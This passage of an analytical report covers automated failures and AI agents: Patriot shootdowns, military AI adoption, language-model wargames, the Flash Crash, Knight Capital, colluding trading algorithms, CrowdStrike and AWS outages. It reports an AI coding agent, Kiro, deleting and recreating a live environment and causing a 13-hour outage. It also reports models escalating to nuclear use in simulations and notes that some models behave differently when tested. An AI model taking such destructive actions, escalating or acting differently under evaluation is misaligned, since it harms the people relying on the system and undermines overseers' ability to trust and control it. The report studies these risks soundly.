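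The Patriot's operating mode was largely automatic, and the Army trained operators to trust the software. The board thought this design suited heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, however, the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each missile. The some 60 Patriot units deployed could have sighted friendly aircraft millions of times. Even at an invented rate of one shootdown per million sightings, two million sightings would lead to about two shootdowns.

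The radio system that identifies friendly aircraft performed "very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), operators had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, so some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied".

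Poor communication links also left a battery "very much alone", with little information from other radars that might have corrected its mistake. Better connections between systems would have made this accident less likely, which is an exception to the idea that connection spreads failures. The crews also lacked time, and a British inquiry concluded that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had delayed firing.

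The board recommended giving operators more control, repairing the identification system and providing safe corridors for returning aircraft. But it judged the Patriot's missile defence a "substantial success", since the batteries engaged all nine missiles and none did any damage. Giving operators more time to check a target protects friendly pilots, but it might let a real missile through.

### Military AI agents in late 2026

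The Patriot of 2003 followed programmed rules for a single job, so it wasn't an AI agent. The United States is now adopting agents for much broader military work. On 9 January 2026 the Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, issued three memoranda that together set what Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) calls a "wartime-speed" agenda. In its AI strategy, the Department of War (2026) lists seven "Pace-Setting Projects", two of which are especially relevant:

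- Swarm Forge brings elite military units together with technology developers to test new ways of fighting with and against AI.
- Agent Network develops AI agents for battle management and decision support. The department has since launched it with the commands responsible for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe, and the official announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, includes targeting in its title.

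Ordinary staff are building agents too. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its personnel commercial AI models for back-office work and other tasks. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026) reports that by September 2026, 1.7 million of the Pentagon's 3 million personnel had used it and about half a million used it almost daily. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gives a higher total from the same week. Staff had built 100,000 agents by April. A later Google-sponsored page, Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, puts the number at more than half a million, but Google sells the tool that staff used to build them.

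Officials give competition as a reason for this pace. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which runs Agent Network, says the projects show the speed "we need to stay ahead". Its head, Cameron Stanley, answered calls to slow AI development by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", according to Graham. Stanley also told a conference that AI "is getting put into everything" and that this scared him, mainly because the department doesn't have enough computing power. The Pentagon plans to put the most capable models on its secret and top-secret networks as well.

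China has similar ambitions, but much less is public about what its forces use. Its 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent warfare" as on the horizon, and the Communist Party's 2022 congress report called for faster development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities. Neither document deals specifically with AI agents, so they are better evidence of China's direction than of its progress.

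No AI agent is publicly known to have caused a military accident. The lack of known accidents is weaker evidence of safety than it would be for driverless cars, because militaries can classify their failures. Also, most agents on GenAI.mil probably do office work, where a mistake would be more like the grocery's wrong order than a Patriot shootdown.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have used simulated crises to study what AI models might recommend in real ones. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight copies of a model each lead an invented nation for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. All five models they tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Xu and colleagues found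 similar behavior in 12 newer models in 2025, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games, for a total of 329 turns. Both players moved at once, and each announced an intention that could differ from what it then did. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The rates for each model were:

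| Share of the model's games | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Reached full strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

No model ever chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost all four of its games without a deadline, but it won six of eight with one, mostly by escalating sharply. Payne points out that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, which may explain part of the change.

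The games also simulated accidents by occasionally replacing a player's move with a more aggressive one, and the opponent couldn't tell that it was a mistake. Both times GPT-5.2 reached full nuclear war, it had chosen a severe but lesser step and the program escalated it.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found far less nuclear use with a different method. It put single multiple-choice questions to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. In questions about escalation, the rate of choosing a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Actual use stayed below 2% for every model.

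Repetition accounts for part of the gap between the two studies. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns with two players, or 32 decisions. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of leading to nuclear use, nearly half of all games would include it. The rest of the gap probably comes from the setup, in which a player could lose outright and some scenarios included a warning that an opportunity might not come again.

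Inconsistent answers may be a bigger practical problem than the average rate. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model each escalation question five times, it gave the same answer every time for only 43% of the questions. For 24%, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, which an officer who asked only once wouldn't see.

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, think the alarm about such results is premature. When they reran a version of the 2024 wargame, asking the model to consider ways of de-escalating before it acted cut its average escalation score by 57%. Making its output less random cut the score by 48%. They tested one small model with ten runs per condition, and escalation still rose over the game's 14 days. Such a large effect from a few dozen words of instructions is reassuring if the military writes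 them well, but careless instructions could undo the improvement.

These games don't show how a government would behave with an AI adviser, because the models played alone, without staff, allies or real consequences. All the models are also older than the best ones now on sale. Neither Payne's study nor Jensen and colleagues' had human players for comparison, but Payne cites an earlier experiment by Lamparth and colleagues in which models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

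### The flash war argument

A "flash war" would be a conflict in which two automated forces escalate faster than their leaders can intervene. The name comes from the Flash Crash of 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Payne cites warnings from Scharre and Johnson that machines could outpace human deliberation and leave leaders less time to decide.

Suppose one side's system mistakes a patrol for an attack and jams the patrol's radar. The other side's system treats the jamming as the start of an attack and fires at the jammer, and the first system then responds to a real attack. If each response takes ten seconds and a commander needs five minutes to understand the situation, the two systems can make 30 moves before anyone has understood the first. The third Patriot incident began in a similar way, when a battery mistakenly tracked a friendly aircraft and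 the aircraft attacked the battery, but it went no further.

The main reply is that commanders have strong reasons to keep control. A force that starts battles nobody ordered endangers its own side, and a state that enters a war by accident bears much of the damage itself, whereas the firms in the race models pass most of the damage on to outsiders. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including the United States and China, have said in some form that humans will control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The exceptions are Israel and North Korea.

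I find this reply convincing for nuclear launch, where leaders have the most to lose from a mistake. Even there, though, they have an incentive to automate. Payne describes experimental work by Horowitz and colleagues which suggests that automating a nuclear threat may make it more credible because it reduces human control.

The reply is weaker for air defence, drones and cyberattacks. The nuclear pledges don't cover these, and a side that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't. Commanders can also have formal control but little control in practice. The Patriot crews were there to supervise the system, but they had been trained to trust it and had only moments to disagree.

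## Market shocks: the Flash Crash, Knight Capital and trading agents

The term "flash war" comes from the Flash Crash on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, when American shares lost hundreds of billions of dollars in value and regained most of it within about 20 minutes. Markets are a good place to study failures that spread at machine speed, because rival firms' programs have traded with one another for years and exchanges time-stamp every order. The programs of 2010 followed fixed rules, so they weren't AI agents, but they traded without a person approving each trade.

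### The Flash Crash, minute by minute

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The E-mini is normally very liquid, so investors can trade large amounts without moving the price much, because many buy and sell orders are waiting near the current price.

The US regulators of shares and futures, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated the crash. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited summary of their staffs' joint report. Investors had worried all day about Greek government debt. Between early morning and 2:30 p.m. in New York, the value of buy orders waiting for the E-mini fell 55%, from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion.

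At 2:32 a mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, at any price. The company had made a sale of this size before, partly by hand and partly with programs that took account of price, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell, compared with 20 minutes this time.

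High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and resell within moments, probably bought the first batch. These firms rarely hold more than three or four thousand contracts between them. They had built up about 3,300 and sold about 2,000 from 2:41 through 2:44. Meanwhile, other firms were buying the E-mini cheaply and selling the matching shares, or a fund that holds them, to profit from the difference in price. Their trades spread the fall from futures in Chicago to the stock market. The E-mini lost about 3% in those four minutes.

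The selling program was now in a feedback loop. High-frequency traders traded nearly 140,000 contracts in those minutes, mostly by reselling the same ones to each other. A program that sells 9% of volume would respond by selling about 12,600 contracts, even though few of the buyers wanted to keep what they bought.

Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 E-mini contracts, about half of the total volume, but added only about 200 to their holdings. The regulators' staff called this a "hot-potato" effect. Unfilled buy orders dropped to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning level, and the price fell another 1.7% in 15 seconds.

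At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Some of the selling pressure eased and buyers came back. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover. The selling program continued until about 2:51, even as prices rose.

A second crisis began in individual shares just as the E-mini was recovering. Many market makers, firms that continuously offer to buy and sell, had set their systems to stop if prices moved too far, so many of them stopped at about the same time. Staff then had to work out whether the prices were real, whether the exchanges would cancel trades, and whether something terrible had happened that they hadn't heard about. Some switched to manual trading but could follow only a few securities.

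With so few genuine bids left, orders to sell at any price were matched with "stub quotes", placeholder bids as low as a penny that market makers posted only because they had to quote a price. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49 and were back at $39.51 by 2:50, according to a source quoted in *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016). Procter & Gamble fell by about 37%, the SEC found. Most prices were back to normal by 3:00. That evening the exchanges and the brokers' own regulator agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40.

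### The dispute over causes

The regulators' staff treated the large sale as the trigger. CME Group (2010), which owns the Chicago exchange, replied that the seller accounted for less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the decline and did more than half of its selling while prices were rising. The claim about timing is consistent with the official figures, which show that the program had sold about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts by 2:45. But CME Group had an interest in defending its market and a customer's trades.

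The 5% figure shows that the seller didn't push the price down alone, but the sale could still have triggered the crash. In the cascade formula from the start of this report, the initial failure makes up only 5% of the expected total when *m* is 0.95.

According to slides for a separate paper, also called *The Flash Crash*, high-frequency traders did not cause the crash. Trading records show that they behaved on 6 May as they had on the previous three days, holding small positions and trading heavily. They could still have made the fall worse, since behaviour that is harmless in a calm market can do damage when buyers are scarce.

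Prosecutors later blamed someone else, Navinder Sarao, who traded from London. He had been "spoofing", or placing orders he intended to cancel, to give other traders a false picture of supply. According to the CFTC (2016), he admitted manipulating the E-mini on at least 12 days, including 6 May 2010. A court order described by Hedgeweek found that his program's orders that day were worth from $170 million to more than $200 million and made up 20 to 29% of all the sell orders waiting in the market. The program changed them more than 81,000 times and cancelled them at 2:40 p.m. New York time, just before the steepest part of the fall.

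Sarao admitted manipulating the market, but Aldrich and colleagues think it highly unlikely that he caused the crash. They examined every E-mini order to the millisecond and found that order imbalances far from the current price, where Sarao placed his orders, had little or no effect on later prices. They think the official explanation, nervous traders and a clumsily executed sale, is enough to account for the crash. They can't rule out that some trading programs watched for orders like Sarao's and reacted to them.

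There is also some doubt about why prices recovered. Aldrich and colleagues noticed that public reports of trades in SPY, a large fund that tracks the S&P 500, grew increasingly late from the start of the crash. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports were labelled as late, and prices began to recover immediately afterwards. Perhaps traders withdrew because they couldn't trust the prices they saw and came back when they could tell which ones were old. In that case, the five-second halt might have been necessary for the recovery but not enough. Aldrich and colleagues call this idea preliminary, and the regulators' staff didn't think data delays were the main cause of the crash.

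CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded in *Crash Cart* that "there was no one culprit". If so, the Flash Crash is a much better example of Perrow's normal accident than the 737 MAX. Apart from Sarao's fraud, most of the parts worked as their owners intended, including the market makers' trading pauses, which left sellers without buyers.

Competition had an indirect role; none of these accounts describes a firm skipping a test to beat a rival. Goldstein, a finance researcher at the Wharton School, points out in *AI Trading in Financial Markets* that high-frequency firms need algorithms to compete. Rivalry over speed therefore helped to remove the time people might have had to intervene, but this is an inference about how the market developed, not a documented cause of that afternoon's crash.

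### New safeguards

The existing market-wide halts had not triggered on 6 May. Within five weeks of the crash, the SEC approved a first new safeguard, a five-minute nationwide pause in trading any S&P 500 share whose price moved by 10% in five minutes. In September it extended the pauses to more shares and approved clearer rules for cancelling trades. According to MarketWatch, the crash shook investors' confidence but also gave regulators more control over trading, much as the Three Mile Island accident did for nuclear power.

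In November 2010 the SEC adopted a market access rule that required brokers to have controls against sending erroneous orders. Knight Capital was the first firm it punished under the rule.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight was an American broker that handled roughly a tenth of trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The main account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

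The New York Stock Exchange was starting a new programme for small investors' orders that morning, which the SEC had approved only on 3 July. To let its customers take part, Knight wrote new code for its router, the software that splits each customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. The accident had four steps:

1. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had left on its servers. Knight reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on.
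2. Power Peg originally had a counter that made it stop once a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved this counter to another part of the software and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.
3. Knight began installing the new code on 27 July. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.
4. When the market opened on 1 August, the reused signal switched on Power Peg on the eighth server. Without its counter, it kept sending orders that Knight had already filled.

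The 212 affected customer orders led to four million trades, about 19,000 per order. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others.

Knight had an early warning. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Someone who read them would have had up to 89 minutes to find the fault before the market opened at 9:30.

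Senior staff noticed a large volume of positions building up when the market opened. But the positions were in an account that collected trades from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where they came from. No automatic control enforced the account's $2 million limit. The router kept trading while technicians looked for the fault. The technicians then removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and Power Peg started running on those as well.

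People saw almost at once that something was wrong, but Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Slow detection was therefore only part of the problem. Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute, so a rule to disconnect first and diagnose later would have been worthwhile even if it had caused many unnecessary disconnections.

Knight had also missed a chance to fix its controls the previous October, when it lost nearly $7.5 million because a trading desk kept using test data after a weekend drill. It changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but didn't check whether other systems could send erroneous orders. The SEC criticized Knight for only preventing a repeat of the same problem. It also thought that a written rule requiring a second person to check the installation could have prevented the August loss.

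The exchange's start date gave Knight a deadline, and a broker that missed it might have lost customers to rivals. The SEC found that Knight had failed to take simple precautions, some of them for years, but it did not find that Knight had rushed because of competition.

Knight bore most of the damage itself. Its trades contributed to price moves of more than 5% in 75 stocks, which gave some investors worse prices and others better ones. Knight paid a $12 million penalty (SEC, 2013), far less than its $460 million trading loss. The risk of such a loss gave Knight a strong reason to be careful, but, like Boeing, it didn't expect the accident. In its reviews, it had never considered that the router might malfunction.

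### Learning algorithms that collude

Programmers chose the rules that the selling program and Knight's router followed, but newer trading algorithms can work out their own strategies. Goldstein and his colleagues Winston Dou and Yan Ji ran experiments in which such algorithms traded in a simulated market.

The algorithms used Q-learning, in which each algorithm keeps a table of the estimated profit from every action in every situation. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another, which it does less often over time. After each result, it adjusts the estimate for the action it took.

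In the simulated market, the algorithms act as speculators who receive information about what an asset is worth. If they all trade aggressively on it, they reduce one another's profits. If they colluded as a cartel, they would trade less and earn more. Nobody told the algorithms to cooperate, and they had no way to communicate, but their profits were often well above the competitive level. They reached this result in two ways, depending on how much noise, or random trading, there was.

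When there was little noise, the algorithms could tell from prices when one of them had traded too aggressively, and the others then traded aggressively in response. Suppose that holding back earns 4 a round, while trading aggressively earns 7 once and then 2 a round for the next four rounds. Over five rounds, holding back earns 20 and trading aggressively earns 15. An algorithm that has tried both often enough learns to hold back.

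When there was a lot of noise, unlucky losses led the algorithms to undervalue aggressive trading. Suppose aggressive trading earns 5 on average and cautious trading earns 4, but one unlucky aggressive trade loses 10. If the algorithm gives new results a weight of 20%, its estimate for aggressive trading drops to 2 (80% of 5, minus 20% of 10). Cautious trading now looks better, and because the algorithm experiments less and less, it may never correct the mistake. If all the algorithms make this mistake, they earn a cartel's profits without any threat to punish those that trade aggressively. Goldstein and his colleagues call this "artificial stupidity". At intermediate levels of noise, neither mechanism produced collusion.

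In both cases the market became less liquid and prices reflected less of what the speculators knew. Lower liquidity can worsen a cascade because each sale pushes the price down further. The Flash Crash was so steep because few buy orders were left to absorb the selling.

In a second set of experiments, the algorithms had some ability to plan ahead. When good news raised an asset's value, they pushed its price above the new value, sold to trend-following traders, and let the price fall back. Again they did this without communicating, and their trading made prices more volatile and fragile.

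Regulators usually need evidence of communication or intent before they punish collusion. Intent also mattered in the case against Sarao, which rested on orders he had meant to cancel. A trading agent's table of expected profits contains no messages or stated intentions, so Goldstein thinks the rules may have to change.

He considers the results credible for real markets because an algorithm can't distinguish a laboratory from a real market. But the simulated market may be unrealistic even if the algorithm behaves the same way in both. In a real market, new firms might enter and undercut the colluders. The experiments are also weak evidence about language models, which are far more complicated than a table of expected profits. Some advanced AI models behave differently when people are testing them.

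### Fleets of agents built on one model

Even agents that never learn to collude may fail together if they run on the same model. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) sets out a mathematical theory of this problem. Nagaraj and Lee work in the US Federal Reserve system but write in a personal capacity, and they describe the paper as preliminary.

Banks usually rely on diversification, because lending to more borrowers makes their losses steadier if the borrowers default for unrelated reasons. Nagaraj and Lee find that diversification doesn't work for a fleet of agents that share a model. They measure danger by expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases, and show that it can't fall below a certain level however large the fleet grows.

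These invented figures illustrate the result. In one fleet, each agent has a 2% chance of failing badly on a given day, independently of the others. A second fleet has the same independent failures, but its agents also share a model with a flaw that makes half of them fail on one day in 100.

| Average share of the fleet that fails on the worst 1% of days | 100 agents | 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
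| Independent failures only | 6.5% | 2.4% |
| Shared model with a flaw | 50% | 50% |

When agents fail independently, a larger fleet has less extreme bad days because good and bad luck average out. This averaging doesn't help with a flaw the agents share, so a bank that adds 9,900 agents as a precaution is no safer on its worst days, when that flaw makes many of them fail together.

Agents that react to one another make this worse. Suppose each failing agent leads another 0.4 agents, on average, to copy its mistake. By the cascade formula, the total number of failures is then about 1.7 times the original number. The share of agents that fail rises from 2% to 3.3% on an ordinary day and from 50% to 83% on a bad day. In Nagaraj and Lee's theory, such a multiplier grows with the agents' deference to their peers and raises both the average harm and the floor.

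If deference also rises under stress, agents can fail together even without a shared flaw. In the example, doubling deference from 0.4 to 0.8 triples the multiplier to 5, so if 2% of agents are failing at the start of the day, 10% are failing by the end.

The two researchers conclude that monitoring can't remove the floor, so firms and regulators have to limit dependence on any single model in advance. They also expect firms to underinvest in limiting that dependence because part of the benefit goes to others, another case of the hazard externality.

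The paper's strongest results concern irreversible harm and assume that no review can catch the harmful action in time. Trading fits only partly. In the 2010 Flash Crash, a five-second pause came in time to help, and exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades, whereas Knight was left with its loss. The paper's numbers are also illustrative, so the theory explains why a floor would exist but not how high it is in any real market.

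### The Bank of England's warnings

Central bankers have become more worried about trading agents over the past year. In October 2025, Jonathan Hall of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee told members of parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that point (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026 he was warning that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The two statements are compatible because the first covered only the risk at the time.

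The most detailed warning came from Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, in *Agents of change*, a speech on 30 June. She said that agents responding in similar ways to the same trigger could amplify volatility in a crisis, especially if their objectives drift from the original ones. She doubted that people could realistically supervise every action an agent takes. Seers, reporting for Reuters in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, described the speech as a possible change of approach after years in which the Bank had considered existing rules sufficient.

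Breeden was describing a possible future. She said trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, though this could change quickly. The OECD's *Bank of England Warns of AI Trading Agents' Financial Risks* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, also describes the harm as something that could plausibly occur. The many recorded accidents with automated trading therefore involved older and simpler programs.

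The Bank had already told parliament in April that it was using simulations to test for herding, in which traders all buy or sell together (Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026)). With the German central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, it is now studying which features of an agent's design lead to herding. Breeden said this work could also explore whether markets need circuit breakers or "kill switches" to limit or stop trading if faulty AI models cause a meltdown. She proposed no specific rules (The Next Web's *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (2026)). In September the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, called for a kill switch (Popowicz's *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (2026)).

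Breeden's ideas about recovery concern cyberattacks and faulty software repairs, which worry her more in the short term than trading does. She asked whether one bank should be able to take over another's basic functions during a disruption, as in a Ukrainian scheme from 2022. Important firms could also keep completely separate backup systems, or be able to rebuild their main systems quickly from scratch.

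### Kill switches and varied agents

Two kinds of pause during the Flash Crash had opposite effects. The exchange paused all trading in the E-mini, and buyers returned. Market makers also paused their own trading, which removed many of the buyers while sell orders kept arriving, and some shares fell to a penny. A kill switch that turned off only the AI agents would act like the market makers' pauses if those agents did much of the buying. Pausing the whole market, the form Breeden mentioned, would be safer.

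A kill switch would also leave firms holding whatever their agents had bought. Knight still had billions of dollars of unwanted positions after its router stopped. Someone at the firm has to be able to take over the trading, which gets harder if agents have done it for years.

AI agents could also make markets steadier. In a simulation by Aldrich and colleagues, the chance of a flash crash depends on the ratio of fast traders who use up liquidity to slower ones who trade on what a company is worth. An agent that could research a company in seconds might trade on its worth while keeping up with the fast traders. In 2010, market makers' staff needed minutes to confirm that no catastrophe had occurred. A capable agent might have checked the news and bought Accenture long before its price fell to one cent. According to The Next Web, firms are also adopting agents because they trade faster and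 more cheaply than people, which benefits investors in ordinary times.

This argument holds only if the agents really differ. A hundred firms could give their agents different strategies, but if the agents all run on the same model, they could still all misread the same headline. Nagaraj and Lee find that variety can limit how far a failure spreads from agent to agent, but that the minimum risk stays the same unless firms prevent the shared failure or stop sharing the model.

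Using several models can also make failures more frequent. Suppose the invented fleet splits its agents equally among four models, each with an independent flaw of the same kind. The average share of agents that fail on the worst 1% of days would drop from 50% to about 15%, but one of the flaws would cause failures about once in 25 days instead of once in 100.

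## Infrastructure errors: CrowdStrike, AWS and Amazon's coding agents

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty file that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. This was a real example of the problem in Nagaraj and Lee's theory, in which one shared flaw hits a whole fleet at once. AI agents played no part in this accident or in the long outage at Amazon's cloud business in October 2025. Both show how badly ordinary automation can fail, so they are a useful baseline for judging the later incidents involving Amazon's coding agents.

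### CrowdStrike's missing input

CrowdStrike's Falcon software watches a computer for signs of attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a serious error brings down the whole machine. Between new versions of the software, CrowdStrike sends out small "channel files" containing rules for recognizing new kinds of attack. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how one of these files caused the crashes:

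1. In February 2024 CrowdStrike added a new type of rule. Its definition listed 21 inputs for Falcon to check, but the code on customers' machines supplied only 20.
2. The rules that CrowdStrike used in testing, and the first several it released, had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so Falcon never needed the missing input.
3. On 19 July CrowdStrike released two more rules, and one of them required a specific value in the 21st field. The program that checks new rules approved them because it also assumed that there were 21 inputs.
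4. Falcon looked for a 21st value, read past the end of the list, and crashed Windows.

Falcon's driver loads early in startup, so restarting a machine could crash it again. By 29 July, ten days after the outage began, about 99% of the Windows machines were back online. The machines didn't crash one another, so this was a common-mode failure rather than a cascade. Computers running Linux or macOS don't use that channel file and kept working, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*.

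A staged release, in which a company sends an update to a small group of machines and checks the results before sending it to more, would have limited the damage. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the machines that crashed, it would have lost about 85,000 of them instead of 8.5 million. According to CrowdStrike (2024), the company already released new versions of Falcon in stages, beginning with its own computers, but it didn't do this for every new set of rules.

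CrowdStrike hurried to send rules out because a customer who hasn't received them may be exposed to a new attack. In its analysis, the company doesn't attribute the missing stages to pressure from rivals. But the earlier rules had worked only because of the wildcard, so their success gave false assurance of the kind that Barkett and colleagues describe at Boeing.

CrowdStrike corrected the fault within eight days by adding a check on the number of inputs and a safeguard against reading past the end of the input list. It also began releasing rules in stages and let customers choose when and where to install them.

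### How two programs erased an address

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and storage to other companies. An AWS outage on 19 and 20 October 2025 lasted about 14 and a half hours. It disabled the messaging service Signal for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*. It also disrupted Snapchat, Fortnite and the payment app Venmo, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

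The outage began in Northern Virginia with DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find DynamoDB through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names into the numeric addresses of machines. AWS updates DynamoDB's DNS records automatically. One program, the Planner, writes plans for which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of another, the Enactor, put the plans into effect independently, so that if one fails, the others can continue.

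AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* describes how two of the Enactors collided:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the last one applied. It then ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner kept producing plans. Another Enactor applied a much newer plan and started deleting the old ones.
3. The delayed Enactor finally reached DynamoDB's main record and overwrote the new plan with its old one. Its earlier check was out of date by then, and it didn't check again.
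4. The other Enactor deleted that old plan as part of its clean-up. This removed every numeric address for DynamoDB in the region and left the records in a state that no Enactor could repair.

The accident resembles Perrow's normal accidents. It required an unlikely interaction between parts that usually worked, and AWS had installed the extra Enactors to make the system safer. But AWS calls the fault a latent defect, and a second check just before the overwrite might have prevented the accident.

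### Why recovery took twelve more hours

Engineers traced the problem to DNS within 50 minutes and restored the records at 2:25 a.m. Pacific time. The original fault therefore lasted two hours and 37 minutes, less than a fifth of the whole outage. Most of the remaining time went on failures that it had set off:

| Pacific time | What failed | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. to 2:40 a.m. | Connections to DynamoDB | DNS had no addresses for it |
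| 11:48 p.m. to 5:28 a.m. | Launches of new virtual servers | The system that manages the physical servers had lost track of many of them |
| 5:28 a.m. to 10:36 a.m. | Network connections for new virtual servers | A backlog of network settings had built up |
| 5:30 a.m. to 2:09 p.m. | Some load balancers, which share out traffic between servers | Health checks failed on servers still waiting for their network settings |

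Virtual servers that were already running stayed up. To launch new ones, AWS's management system needs a current "lease" on the underlying physical server, which it renews every few minutes using DynamoDB. Leases ran out while DynamoDB was unreachable. When DynamoDB came back, the management system tried to renew them all, but the attempts took so long that they timed out before finishing, which created more work.

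For example, suppose the system can renew 100 leases a minute and an attempt expires after five minutes. It can renew the leases of 300 waiting servers in three minutes, but if 10,000 are waiting, the last one would wait 100 minutes, so nearly all the attempts expire and have to start again. The system can stay busy indefinitely without catching up. Waymo's remote staff faced a similar backlog during the San Francisco blackout two months later.

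AWS had no established procedure for recovering from this. After trying several other remedies, its engineers limited the incoming work at 4:14 a.m. and restarted some of the management machines, which cleared the queues.

The load balancers failed because an automatic safeguard took working capacity out of service. New servers failed their health checks while they waited for network settings, passed the next check, and then failed again. AWS's systems kept removing and restoring them, which overloaded the health checks and triggered the safeguard. Connection errors stopped after engineers switched the safeguard off at 9:36 a.m.

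For almost the first three hours, customers couldn't open support cases either. The support site had moved to another region as planned, and it could bypass the account system if that system failed. But the account system returned wrong responses instead of failing, so the site locked out legitimate users.

AWS had earlier warnings that a fault in this region could spread. SiliconANGLE (2025) notes that an outage there four years before had also started with DNS errors and taken many outside services offline. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* covers a DynamoDB failure in September 2015 that also affected other services. These warnings were about dependence on shared services rather than the particular defect.

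Afterwards, AWS turned off the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix the defect. It also planned to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove at once, test the recovery of the lease system, and slow incoming work when queues grow. Most of these changes restore slack to the system. AWS doesn't mention competition as a cause, but a company is unlikely to make such an admission in an account of its own outage.

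### Kiro and the 13-hour interruption

AWS launched its coding agent, Kiro, in July 2025. In mid-December, an AWS system was down for 13 hours after engineers let Kiro change it, according to four people quoted in the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’* (February 2026). They said Kiro had decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment" in which the system ran. Rebuilding from scratch is a common fix for a test system, but it takes a live service offline until the rebuild is finished.

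Employees told the Financial Times that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave the tools the same permissions. Normally a second person has to approve a change to a live system, but the engineers involved didn't need that approval. Three employees linked an earlier disruption to another Amazon tool, Q Developer. A senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable" and said that engineers had let the AI resolve an issue without intervening.

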